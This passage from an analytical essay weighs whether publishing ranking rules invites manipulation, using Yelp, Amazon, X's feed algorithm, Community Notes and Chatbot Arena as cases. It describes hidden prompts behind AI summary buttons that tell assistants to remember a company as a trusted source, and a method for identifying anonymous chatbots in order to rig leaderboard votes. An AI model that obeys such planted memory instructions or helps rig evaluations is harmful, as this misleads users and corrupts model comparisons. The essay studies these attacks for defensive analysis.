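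Two 2025 studies suggest that this lack of competition matters a great deal. The rating company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by Pravda, a large network of pro-Russian websites, and found that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found that only 5% of the answers they collected repeated disinformation, and 8% cited a Pravda site. They thought the chatbots cited these sites mainly where reliable coverage was scarce.

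The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard asked about 15 claims that the network was known to promote, so its figure shows what happens when a user asks about something the propagandists have covered, and is a poor guide to answers in general. Both studies are small, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

Companies are trying similar methods for profit. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported more than 50 different hidden prompts, from 31 companies, behind buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. The prompts contained instructions for the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, not how often assistants followed them. The companies needed to know only that some assistants have a memory, a feature that operators advertise.

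### Yelp's secret filter and its visible results

Yelp uses software with secret rules to pick out reviews it doesn't trust. It leaves these reviews out of a business's rating but still lets visitors read them on a separate page, so outsiders can see which reviews were picked out without knowing why.

Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, used Yelp's filtering decisions to study why businesses cheat. They collected more than 300,000 reviews of Boston-area restaurants, about 16% of which Yelp had filtered. Filtered reviews tended to be more extreme than the rest, whether favourable or unfavourable.

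Restaurants with few reviews, or with recent bad ones, were more likely to have suspicious five-star reviews. Chains had fewer, probably because their customers already know what to expect and pay less attention to Yelp. Restaurants with more competition received more suspicious bad reviews. Secrecy evidently didn't stop businesses from trying to fake reviews when they had a lot to gain.

The study counts the reviews that Yelp filtered out, which exclude the fakes that got through and surely include some honest reviews. Luca and Zervas partly addressed this with a second dataset of businesses that Yelp had caught in a sting operation trying to buy reviews. Those businesses fitted the same pattern, so the conclusions about motives don't depend entirely on the filter. But neither dataset shows how much fraud the filter missed.

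Other researchers used the visible results to work out what the filter selected for. In *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013) trained software to predict which reviews Yelp had filtered. They tested it on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered reviews, so guessing would have been right half the time.

Software that used only the words of the reviews was right about 68% of the time. Similar software had reached about 90% on fake reviews that researchers had paid people to write, so Yelp's filter probably did not rely mainly on language. Accuracy rose to roughly 85% when the software also used data on behaviour, such as how many reviews a person posted in a day and how similar those reviews were.

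This doesn't prove that Yelp used those signals, because other signals correlated with them would produce the same results. A fraudster could still use such a copy to screen reviews before posting them, much as attackers test their attacks on a substitute model. Hiding the filtered reviews would make copying harder, but it would also stop businesses and researchers from checking the filter's decisions.

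However, the copy may not have revealed much that a fraudster could use. If Yelp's filter relies on behaviour, a fraudster who knows this still has to run many believable accounts for months, whereas they could get past a filter that relies on wording by rewording a review in a minute.

### Making fake reviews more expensive

Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared two travel sites where fake reviews cost different amounts to post. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked a night through the site.

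The researchers tested whether the gap between a hotel's reviews on the two sites depended on its owner's motive to cheat, since average ratings could differ simply because the sites attract different travellers. A small owner with one independent hotel keeps the whole benefit of a fake review. A company with many branded hotels has more to lose, because a scandal at one could damage the others.

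The study covered nearly 3,000 US hotels, which averaged about 120 TripAdvisor reviews each. The researchers estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel next door to such an independent hotel had about six more fake negative reviews than a hotel with no close neighbour.

Nobody observed these fake reviews directly, and a real difference between the sites' customers could explain the result if that difference happened to vary with hotel ownership in the same way. Such a difference is less likely to explain the negative reviews of neighbouring hotels, since travellers on one site have little reason to dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door.

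Requiring reviewers to book a room makes some fake reviews much more expensive than others. Suppose a room costs $150 and the booking site keeps $30. An owner who books an empty room in their own hotel to post a fake review loses only the $30. Posting one about a competitor costs the full $150, most of which goes to the competitor.

Sellers on Amazon get around such a requirement by recruiting reviewers. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied the private Facebook groups where this happens. The reviewer buys the product on Amazon, which sees a real purchase by a real person, then posts a five-star review and gets the money back from the seller, sometimes with a few dollars extra.

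A fake review costs the seller less than the refund paid for it, because the seller also receives most of the sale price. Suppose a gadget sells for $20, costs $5 to make and deliver, and Amazon keeps $3 of the price. The seller receives $17, refunds $20 and gives away a $5 product, so the review costs $8. That may be well worth paying if the review helps sell several more gadgets.

The researchers followed about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews. Ratings, review numbers and sales rose during the buying. After sellers stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, particularly for new products, which suggests that many buyers had been misled about quality.

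Amazon eventually deleted roughly half the reviews of these products, but took more than 100 days on average. If half of a seller's fake reviews are deleted, each remaining one effectively costs $16 instead of $8. But a review deleted after 100 days may already have earned back its cost. Faster deletion would hurt the seller even if Amazon published exactly how it chose which reviews to delete, provided that sellers couldn't use that information to avoid deletion.

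### Reviews written by machines

Language models have made convincing reviews much easier to write. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, asked people to tell real product reviews from machine-written ones. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance. Language models did no better.

Participants saw only the text, while a review site can also examine the account and its purchases. Meng and colleagues conclude that sites without reliable proof of purchase are now vulnerable to industrial-scale fraud. Their result also makes it less useful to keep a text filter secret, since a fraudster can keep generating variations until some get through.

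Proof of purchase may not be enough either. In 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, examined nearly 30,000 reviews of popular Amazon products and judged about 3% to be machine-written. Most of these carried Amazon's "verified purchase" label. Honest customers probably wrote some of them with a chatbot's help, so the figure doesn't measure fraud. But the results do show that the label is weak evidence that a person wrote the review.

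### Cost, secrecy and the alternative nobody sees

The evidence fits the view that the cost of faking a signal matters more than keeping the signal secret. Link farms and content farms flourished while pages and articles were cheap to produce. TripAdvisor attracted more suspicious reviews than Expedia, which required reviewers to have made a booking. Amazon's purchase requirement gave less protection because a refund cancelled most of the cost.

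None of these cases tests the two explanations against each other. Mayzlin and colleagues compared two sites where fake reviews cost different amounts to post, but neither site published how it detected fraud, so the study can't show what effect publication would have had. Cost and secrecy also overlap. If each failed attempt costs fraudsters something, hiding what a filter looks for raises the cost of each successful fake, because more attempts fail.

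Defenders of secrecy can reply that these systems might have done much worse if their rules had been public. Suppose fraudsters post 100 fake reviews and a secret filter catches 60. An outsider who sees the 40 successful fakes can't tell from them whether secrecy helped. With a published filter, fraudsters might have learned to get 80 through, in which case secrecy halved the damage, or critics might have helped repair the filter so that perhaps only 20 got through. Secrecy may also discourage some people from trying at all, and no data would record them.

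Comparing secret sites with open ones wouldn't settle whether secrecy reduces fraud, because operators choose whether to hide their rules. A site under heavy attack has more reason to hide them, so secret sites could suffer more fraud even if secrecy helps. The Google leak was closer to an experiment because Google didn't choose when it happened. But it revealed the names of signals without their weights, and the trial had already confirmed that clicks affect rankings. Measuring the leak's effect would require Google's own records of spam before and after it.

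## X's published recommendation algorithm

Unlike Google, the social network X (formerly Twitter) has published its ranking weights. It released them in spring 2023, left them out when it published a rebuilt system in January 2026, and released the new weights that August. If disclosure invites manipulation, X should have seen more manipulation after the weights came out than while they were secret.

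The code's release is a seriously flawed experiment because much else changed around the same time. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and then let many of its engineers go. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of which accounts Twitter made visible, cites research that found more hate speech and automated activity after the takeover. Without a version of Twitter that kept its code secret for comparison, an increase in fake accounts in April 2023 could come from the takeover, the published code or both.

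### A score made of predictions

X's default feed, For You, ranks posts separately for each user. In the 2023 version, the software gathered roughly 1,500 candidate posts, and a model estimated how likely the user was to like each one, reply to it, repost it and so on. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write a post's score as

*S* = Σ *w*ₖ*p*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the predicted probability of action *k* and *w*ₖ is the weight on that action. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. The 2026 version makes its predictions with a different model but still adds them up this way. Later steps adjust the score, for instance to stop one author from filling the feed.

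In 2023 Twitter's algorithm gave a like a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. A reply counted as much as 27 likes, the same ratio as on the invented video site. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, misreported this as 27 reposts, possibly because Twitter changed its file of weights soon after publishing it.

A more important mistake is to treat the weights as points for things people actually do, when the algorithm multiplies them by the predicted probability of each action. On the day of the August 2026 release, Malk, in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, told readers that sharing a post's link was worth 40 times as much as a like. The ratio of the weights is right, since copying the link had a weight of about 20 and a like 0.5. But suppose the model gives a user a 10% chance of liking a post and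 a 0.1% chance of copying its link. The like then adds 0.05 to the score and the link adds 0.02, so the like matters more. The factor of 40 applies only to equal changes in probability, where an extra percentage point adds 0.2 for the link and 0.005 for the like.

When someone actually copies a post's link, that adds nothing directly to the post's score. It counts only if it changes the model's later predictions, and outsiders can't calculate by how much because X hasn't published the full model. Unlike the attacker on the invented video site, someone who fakes 100 replies on X can't work out exactly how much they would help.

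Researchers disagree about whether the 2023 system used actual or predicted engagement. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz says the 2023 system counted actual likes and shares, and only the 2026 system predicts them. Soon after the 2023 release, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the formula was based on predictions, as Li and Gao do.

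### Silencing an account by blocking it

Twitter published its code on March 31, 2023. Musk predicted that people would find many mistakes and promised to fix them quickly, citing the open-source operating system Linux as the model. According to CyberScoop's *Twitter's recommendation algorithm opens platform to manipulation, bot attacks, researcher finds* (2023), an Argentine developer reported a problem the next day. If enough accounts blocked, muted, reported or unfollowed the same person, they could lower that person's reputation score and make their posts harder to find, and the person had no way to appeal.

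On April 3, Mitre, a nonprofit that catalogues software flaws, listed the problem as CVE-2023-29218. NIST, which adds severity ratings to the catalogue, judged the attack simple to carry out and possible without special access.

It is unclear whether publication helped attackers much. According to the catalogue entry, people used the method in March and April 2023. Twitter released the code on the last day of March, so any use that month came before publication or within hours of it. On April 1, a Twitter user wrote that botnets and activist groups were "crushing accounts" this way. Neither claim is strong evidence. The entry has no figures, and Mitre would not tell CyberScoop who had submitted it.

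Anyone who has used a block button might guess that being blocked counts against an account, and the published code confirmed it. That probably encouraged some attackers, but it also gave people who had lost their audience a possible explanation.

Twitter made no repair. It replied that letting blocks and reports affect ranking was "a conscious design decision", and in June Mitre marked the entry as disputed. Anderson's argument that openness helps attackers and defenders equally depends on the owner fixing whatever outsiders find, but Twitter didn't accept that anything was broken. Twitter had a point, because a site that ignored blocks might keep promoting people whom many users find abusive. But it could still have made the attack more expensive, for example by counting only blocks from accounts with a paid blue check mark, as one user suggested.

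According to Social Media Today, some users were still complaining to X in January 2026 that long-circulating block lists could reduce the reach of the people on them. By then, blocks affected the feed differently. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the code X published in 2025 and found that the reputation score affected the main feed only as one input to the ranking model. An attacker could therefore no longer work out from the code how much damage a lower score would do.

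### What Twitter's critics gained in 2023

Narayanan considered the formula the most important thing Twitter had revealed, and pointed out that it wasn't in the code. Twitter adjusted the weights so often that it stored them separately and had to publish them in another file. The code showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. It also contained markers for whether a user was a Democrat or a Republican, and for whether Musk had written a tweet.

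Twitter held back most of the code for training the models that detect rule-breaking posts, because it feared people would use it to evade detection. Narayanan thought it was too early to tell whether the rest of the release would make the algorithm easier to game. He expected a platform could detect gaming and adjust its ranking in response, but doubted Twitter still had enough engineers to do it well.

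Measuring the effect soon became harder. CSMaP's *Twitter's Transparency Theater* describes how researchers could collect more than 3 million tweets a day for free until Twitter began charging prices that universities couldn't afford. Although outsiders could now read how the feed worked, they had lost much of the data they needed to count fake accounts or coordinated blocking.

### Two releases without weights

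On January 10, 2026, Musk promised to publish a new version of the algorithm within a week and another every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X published the code on January 20 and next updated it on May 15. In the notes to the May version, X (2026) said that a model based on Grok, its sister company's chatbot, now learned each user's preferences from their past behaviour. The notes included the formula but not the values of its weights. Engadget reported in early 2026 that X had left the weights out "for security reasons".

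People wrote guides to the new algorithm anyway. In a thread with more than 350,000 views, one user assured readers that X would reward conversation. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that nobody could draw such conclusions from what X had released. The technology site PiunikaWeb (2026) told readers in January that old tricks such as stuffing posts with hashtags would no longer help much. An interactive guide from May, *The X algorithm, reverse-engineered in plain sight* (2026), let readers adjust the weights and see the order of a feed change.

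While X withheld the weights, people still tried to game the ranking, but they had to guess the weights, much like the loan applicants in Ghalme and colleagues' model. The last published weights, from 2023, made a reply worth 27 likes. When X published its new weights, a reply was worth only 10. Anyone who had relied on the old ratio until then would probably have put too much effort into getting replies. X might welcome that if it wasted spammers' time, but the old ratio would also mislead musicians, shops and journalists who only wanted to know how to reach their followers.

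### The August weights and the missing prompts

In July 2026 Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to have outside reviewers check that it matched the system in use, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). On August 13 X released much more of it. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that the published code had grown 10 to 15 times and now included the weights. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said the company would consider improvements submitted by the public.

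According to a statement quoted in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026), X wanted people to be able to judge for themselves whether it was limiting their reach. X also began testing a tool that shows users any labels that might make their posts less visible.

The weight on a reply was 13.5 in 2023 and 5 three years later. Björkegren and colleagues' method would produce a cut like this if replies had become easier to fake, and language models can now write them in bulk. But X could have made the cut at any time in those three years, so outsiders can't tell whether it was reacting to fake replies, preparing to publish the algorithm or doing neither.

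X again withheld some material, including the prompts that tell its spam-detecting language models what to look for. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*, a blog post by Clayton Bax, quotes a comment in X's code saying the prompts were left out "to reduce gameability of the system". *What's missing*, part of an anonymous guide to the release, lists other gaps, including some rule files, the learned parameters of the ranking model in use, and several severity cutoffs that X blanked out.

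However, X published many of the rules around the prompts. One of its checks for coordinated spam examines a reply only if the author of the original post has at least 1,000 followers, and it skips replies from government accounts and accounts with a high reputation. Fixed rules can also cancel the language model's flags, for example if it flagged only one post in the thread.

The tests on chatbot filters by Weeks and colleagues suggest that X had good reason to hide the prompts. A spammer with the prompts could run them on a similar language model and reword replies until they passed. But the published thresholds may also help spammers, without any testing, because they show which replies this check never examines. X ignores replies under small accounts because few people see them, so a spammer who moves there escapes the check but loses most of the audience. The exemption for accounts with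 a high reputation could be more useful to spammers, and it gives them a reason to buy or hack one.

Bax also found a flaw that affects ordinary users. X's code can reduce a reply's ranking score to zero without applying a label if the author belongs to an exempt group. The new tool shows only labels, so these users might not learn from it why their replies ranked so low. Bax hadn't seen the tool's output and couldn't tell how often this happens. Still, Bax found the problem soon after the release, which is the kind of outside help supporters of disclosure hope for, though it will do users little good unless X acts on it.

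### How posters and X responded

Advice based on the new weights spread quickly. Within four days, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) had repeated the claim that a copied link was worth 40 likes, citing Business Insider. Two weeks after the release, *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) explained "reply loops" to musicians who wanted to promote their work.

X then kept changing the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a December 2026 thread, the X user Mick tracks the changes by reading each release with the help of Anthropic's Claude. The table compares Mick's figures with those from August and converts both into equivalent numbers of likes.

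| Predicted action | Weight in August | Weight in December | Worth in likes, August | Worth in likes, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking the post | 0.5 | 0.708 | 1 | 1 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 | −86 | −79 |

Converting the weights to likes matters because multiplying every weight by the same number would leave the order of posts unchanged. The penalty for "not interested" shrank from 86 likes to 79, because its weight grew by 29% while the weight on a like grew by 42%. Mick presents the new weight as a heavier penalty. A copied link lost almost a third of its value relative to a like. By December, people who still followed the August advice were relying on a number that was both misleading and out of date.

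X may have made likes count for more because people had begun begging for copied links, but it could have had many other reasons. Its first two increases in the "not interested" penalty were exactly 10% each, which looks more like routine tuning than a response to a particular attack.

The penalties for engagement bait, meaning posts that push people to reply, share or click, are better evidence that X was worried about gaming. On November 19 X added labels for such posts but left them switched off. In the release that Mick describes, the software looks up these labels for the top 200 posts it might show a user. According to X, the software ignores predicted replies to a post labeled as reply bait, and treats share and click bait the same way. The final switch that turns on the penalty isn't in the public code, so Mick could only guess that the penalty was already in force.

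The code also refers to a check for "copy link bait". Copying a link was the action that guides had been recommending since August, so this check is the closest thing to evidence that publication changed what people posted. But X could have added it as a precaution, before seeing any such posts.

X was also making changes of this kind before it published the weights. In July it tightened its detection of engagement bait. Moon (2026) reports in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* that X also began that month to favour replies from people a user already follows. Publishing the weights can't have caused those changes, and X might have added the November labels even if it had kept the weights secret.

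Publishing the penalties could reduce bait. Mick warns readers in the thread that posting bait to get replies may lose them the points they hoped to gain, and advises them to answer people who reply to them. Honest users who follow this advice will probably post less bait. Spammers can use the same thread to look for wording that the labels miss, but without the prompts they have to test posts on X itself.

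### What an audit could trace

Code audits of recommendation systems are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 studies of algorithms in which only one inspected source code, and that one looked at news apps. Their November 2026 audit covers X's older repository, which has about 615,000 lines and was last substantially updated in 2025. They traced each decision in the finished feed back through the code until they found its source or reached a point where the software depends on something X didn't publish.

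They found 13 dead ends and sorted the parts of the system into four tiers.

| Tier | What outsiders can see | Example | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its settings | The formula that puts reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 | 0 |
| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the settings in use | The weights in the ranking score | 3 |
| Interface only | That the software calls another service, and what it gets back | Grok's labels for each post | 6 |
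| Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts that get extra chances to appear | 4 |

The parts that decide which posts to remove and how to rank the rest were mostly in the middle two tiers. All 30 ranking weights defaulted to zero in this code, and X set the real values elsewhere. Grok could label a post as spam or low quality, but the release didn't define those terms. X published the current weights in its newer repository in August, but it still withheld the prompts, and the only ranking model it released was a small demonstration version. Outsiders therefore can't confirm that the published code matches what X runs, as Bax points out in a companion post, *Excluded to reduce gameability*.

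Old code could also mislead readers. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings that no longer exist, all in parts of the 2023 system that the main feed had stopped using. These settings included the earlier ranking weights and filters against posts from competitors. Someone who didn't check whether the feed still used this code could accuse X of something it no longer does, or waste time trying to game the feed with it.

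The audit did raise questions that outsiders might never have thought to ask. For example, X's code can label posts as left, right or neutral and count how many of each a user sees. Bekavac and Mayer found no sign that these labels affect ranking, but couldn't tell what else X does with the counts. They list the points where their audit could go no further as a guide for researchers who request data under the EU's Digital Services Act.

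They also accept that some secrecy is justified, because full disclosure of moderation rules would help coordinated groups evade them. Thickstun was harsher about the January release and told Engadget that it created a pretence of transparency without making a real audit possible. Media researchers in Germany expressed similar doubts in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*.

Partial releases probably hinder auditors more than attackers. A spammer only needs to know whether a trick works, and can find out by trying it. An auditor who wants to know whether X favours paying subscribers must compare many users, which requires either the full model or a lot of data.

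Even so, a partial release can be useful if it includes the right facts. Li and Gao used the 2023 formula and weights to simulate how X spread posts during the 2024 US election. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of engagement for those linking to unreliable sources and 46% for those linking to reliable ones. Because the formula is a sum, many quick likes can make up for a lack of replies. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage this gave unreliable sources, and sometimes increased it. A rule that promoted a post only if the model also predicted enough replies or quotes worked much better. The simulation doesn't test how people would react to such a rule. If X adopted and published it, propagandists would have a new reason to ask for replies.

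### Looking for a rise in manipulation

No published study appears to have measured whether manipulation increased after any of X's releases. The posting guides show that many people wanted to use what X had published, but such guides appeared even when X left out the weights. A thread's popularity also doesn't prove that its readers changed what they posted, or that the changes worked.

The August release would allow a better test than counting fake accounts before and after it. The published weight on copying a link was far higher than people had probably assumed, and the weight on replies was lower than in 2023. The weight on likes had not changed. If people respond to published weights, requests to copy a link should have become more common after August 13, requests for replies should have become rarer, and requests for likes should have changed little. Staff cuts or a new wave of bots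 would be more likely to affect all three.

Researchers could count such requests if they could afford to buy enough posts, or if X released this data for free, as it does for Community Notes, its crowd-sourced fact-checking system. But they would still see only attempts, because X alone can tell whether the accounts that copied the links were real and whether the posts then reached more people.

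## Crowd-rating systems whose rules and data are public

X publishes both the code and the data behind Community Notes, though it released the code for its main feed piecemeal. It says it does this so that anyone can audit Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. After 48 hours, anyone can download the ratings and run the scoring software on them. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by public votes, has also published a large part of its voting history. Researchers have used this material to attack copies of both systems, so we can compare how openness helps attackers with how it helps the people who fix the systems.

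### How Community Notes looks for agreement

Community Notes shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, and it works out who usually disagrees from their past ratings. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear.

A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The software predicts each rating as

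predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the global mean, or how helpful people find notes overall. The rater intercept, *i*ᵤ, is higher for people who approve of most notes. The rater factor, *f*ᵤ, places each person on a scale that usually matches left and right in politics. The note factor, *f*ₙ, measures which end of that scale the note appeals to. The note intercept, *i*ₙ, is the support that the other terms don't account for. The software picks the values that best fit the real ratings, with a penalty for large values.

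X normally shows a note only if its intercept is above 0.40. The note's factor must also be between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose five people at +0.4 on the political scale rate a note helpful and five people at −0.4 rate it unhelpful. The global mean and the typical rater intercept are both about 0.17. Subtracting both leaves 0.66 for each helpful rating and −0.34 for each unhelpful one. If we ignore the penalty, the note intercept is the midpoint between the two camps, 0.16, so the note stays hidden. Another hundred supporters at +0.4 would not change the intercept, because the software attributes their support to shared politics. If the five opponents also rated the note helpful, the intercept would be 0.66.

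An attacker therefore gains nothing from many accounts that all seem to think alike. But if eight fake accounts at −0.4 rate the note helpful, the average in that camp rises from −0.34 to about 0.28. The intercept rises to 0.47, and X shows the note.

### Faking agreement on X's own data

In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack on the data X had published by January 2025, which covered 1.85 million notes and 126.9 million ratings. Four of the seven researchers, including X's Keith Coleman, work on Community Notes. The other three are at Stanford, and one of them had interned on the Community Notes team.

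The attacker first has to place fake accounts across the political scale. An account's position depends entirely on how it has rated notes, so an account that rates notes as a left-wing user would is placed among left-wing users. X releases ratings two days late, so the attacker can't look up the scores of the newest notes. The researchers instead trained a small model to estimate a note's scores from its wording. They then simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 notes, and the accounts' positions were spread between −0.4 and 0.4.

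The researchers then took notes less than two weeks old and calculated how many extra ratings would lift each one over the threshold. They left out older notes because X locks their status. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten extra ratings.

| Notes with an intercept below | Fake accounts placed between −0.4 and 0.4 | Fake accounts placed between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
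| −0.05 (rated "not helpful") | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the median) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

Selvam and colleagues give 10.7% as their main result, but it relies on more extreme positions than their simulated accounts reached. The 7.0% figure fits the rest of the experiment better. In either case, the attack works mainly on borderline notes, and so few ratings could not rescue any note that raters had broadly rejected. This limit gives only partial protection, because the intercept measures agreement rather than truth, and a false note on an obscure subject may well be borderline.

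An attacker could also use an odd property of the mathematics. The software in effect fits a straight line to a plot of each rating against the rater's position, and the note intercept is the line's height at zero. Suppose every rater so far sits near −0.5 and likes the note. One "not helpful" rating from someone at −1 tilts the line steeply upwards, which raises its height at zero. So in rare cases a vote against a note can help it appear. Selvam and colleagues call this property arguably undesirable, and it would be hard to notice without the published formula.

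### What the attack would cost

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of manipulating one note as

*C* = *c*ₘ + *n*ᵥ × *n*ₐ × *c*ₐ + *n*ᵥ × *c*ᵥ,

where *c*ₘ is the cost of the prediction model, *n*ᵥ is the number of ratings needed, *n*ₐ is the number of accounts needed for each rating, *c*ₐ is the cost of an account and *c*ᵥ is the cost of casting a rating. Before the fix, any account could rate any note, so *n*ₐ was 1.

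| Part of the attack | Estimated price | Cost for ten ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Building the prediction model | Almost nothing | $0 |
| Keeping accounts | $3 each for a month of phone service | $30 |
| Casting ratings | 5 cents each (10 seconds at California's minimum wage) | $0.50 |
| Total | | $30.50 |

Openness matters most in the table's first row. Because X publishes its code and ratings, an attacker can train the prediction model for less than $20, or free with a trial. Selvam and colleagues see no way to raise this cost much without giving up open data.

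Hiding the data might not stop the attack, though. An attacker could still roughly position accounts by rating notes the way a committed Democrat or Republican would. But they could no longer check where the accounts had ended up, find notes close to the threshold, or calculate how many ratings each note needed. They would probably waste accounts, the expensive part of the attack, on notes that never appeared.

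The $30.50 figure leaves out some costs. An X official told Canada's parliament, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca, that contributors need a verified phone number and an account at least six months old, and that X admits applicants through a randomised process. Ten phone plans would cost $180 for six months, instead of $30. The formula also includes only the ratings on the target note. The 100 earlier ratings that position each account would add about $50 at the same wage, unless the attacker automated them. However, the attacker could use the same accounts on many notes.

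Reusing accounts would expose them to safeguards that the study left out. Selvam and colleagues attacked only the core formula, and X runs several other checks:

- It looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously correlated. X's announcement of one extension, quoted by Social Media Today, explains that such ratings no longer help a note to appear.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters and holds back notes that score too low without them.
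- It requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the political scale. This does little against the attack, which fakes support from both sides anyway.

Real users would also respond, because a note that X displays attracts many new ratings, which can push a poor note back below the threshold. A successful attack on the live system would therefore probably have taken more resources than estimated, but nobody has measured how much more.

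### A repair that X can publish

X's fix makes it harder for attackers to choose which notes their accounts influence. Contributors can still rate any note, but X also asks some of them to rate particular notes. The software calculates a second score from only the ratings that X asked for. If this second score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X doesn't show the note.

Suppose X asks a random 1% of contributors to rate each note. An attacker who needs ten ratings from that sample must then run about 1,000 fake accounts. This raises *n*ₐ in the cost formula from 1 to 100 and the price of the attack from $30.50 to about $3,000. Asking fewer people would raise the price further, but a score based on a handful of ratings is unreliable and might block good notes by chance.

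The hundredfold increase is a calculation for an example rate of 1%. Selvam and colleagues report no simulated attack on the repaired system, so they don't show how close the real increase comes to the calculated one.

X's random choice of which accounts to ask works much like a cipher's key, which systems taught by the public usually lack. X can publish the rule without helping attackers much, because they still can't predict which accounts it will ask about the note they want to promote. X also makes a fresh choice for each note, so a leak of the accounts chosen for one would reveal nothing about those chosen for the next.

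X deployed the fix before *Gaming Consensus* came out, so the paper's readers learned of the weakness only after a defence was in place. X also released the fix with the rest of the code. By contrast, when outsiders reported the mass-blocking problem in Twitter's feed in 2023, the company did not fix it.

### Manipulation in the open

The documented attempts on X are much cruder than the simulated attack, and most aim to remove notes. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election. They protected posts by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and other Conservatives, sometimes by submitting identical notes saying no correction was needed. They also voted against 97% of the corrective notes on the same posts. An unusually large share of the notes on 84 posts lost their visible status. Indicator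 could not establish who ran the accounts, and thought this might be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes.

Others recruit their followers openly. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) found that Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, had asked its subscribers to vote down a note on one of its X posts. The note disappeared about a day later. CJR found at least 20 more such requests by this channel and one other.

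de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The trust-consensus paradox*, describe an influencer who claimed that Hurricane Milton was manufactured and asked followers to vote down the correction. Unhelpful ratings surged within an hour, and X then removed the note. Another prolific poster, Jackson Hinkle, made 24 such requests in 2024, and half of the posts concerned no longer carry a visible note. The same researchers found no strong evidence of effective manipulation by foreign governments.

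Some of these notes might have disappeared anyway, since displaying a note attracts opponents as well as supporters. The hurricane case is the most convincing because the ratings changed so soon after the appeal. None of these campaigns needed the published formula. Anyone can guess that "not helpful" votes hurt a note, and a rule that requires both sides to agree gives each side nearly a veto.

Truong and colleagues simulated such campaigns by running X's code on 20,000 invented notes and 10,750 invented raters. When about 12% of the raters always marked down notes they found helpful, the system hid every helpful note and showed only unhelpful ones. X's software normally discards raters who keep disagreeing with the consensus, but above 12% the saboteurs had changed the consensus. Saboteurs who coordinated against particular notes could suppress them with between 5% and 20% of the raters.

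X reported about 1.3 million contributors in November 2025, so 12% would be 156,000 people, although far fewer might be enough if most contributors rarely vote. Even when every rater was honest, the invented system hid more than 40% of the helpful notes, largely because most notes get ratings from only a few people. When every rater rated every note, it missed only 1.3%.

No one has published evidence that attackers have faked agreement on X in the way Selvam and colleagues describe. Such an attack would be harder to spot than an appeal on Telegram, because the accounts would seem to belong to people with different politics. But journalists and researchers can search the public ratings for signs of it, which they can't do on a site that keeps its votes private.

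### Voting for a chatbot in disguise

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows a visitor answers from two unnamed chatbots and asks which is better. It reveals the names after the vote. The website turns the votes into ratings such that the chance of chatbot *A* beating chatbot *B* is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

where *R*_A and *R*_B are their ratings. A chatbot rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. A high place is valuable publicity, and anonymity is supposed to stop people from voting for a favourite.

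Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that anonymous chatbots are easy to identify from their answers. They put the same questions to 22 chatbots many times and trained simple software to recognise each one by the words it used. With well-chosen questions, the software could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a particular chatbot had written an answer. An attacker could use such software to vote for a chosen chatbot whenever its answers appeared.

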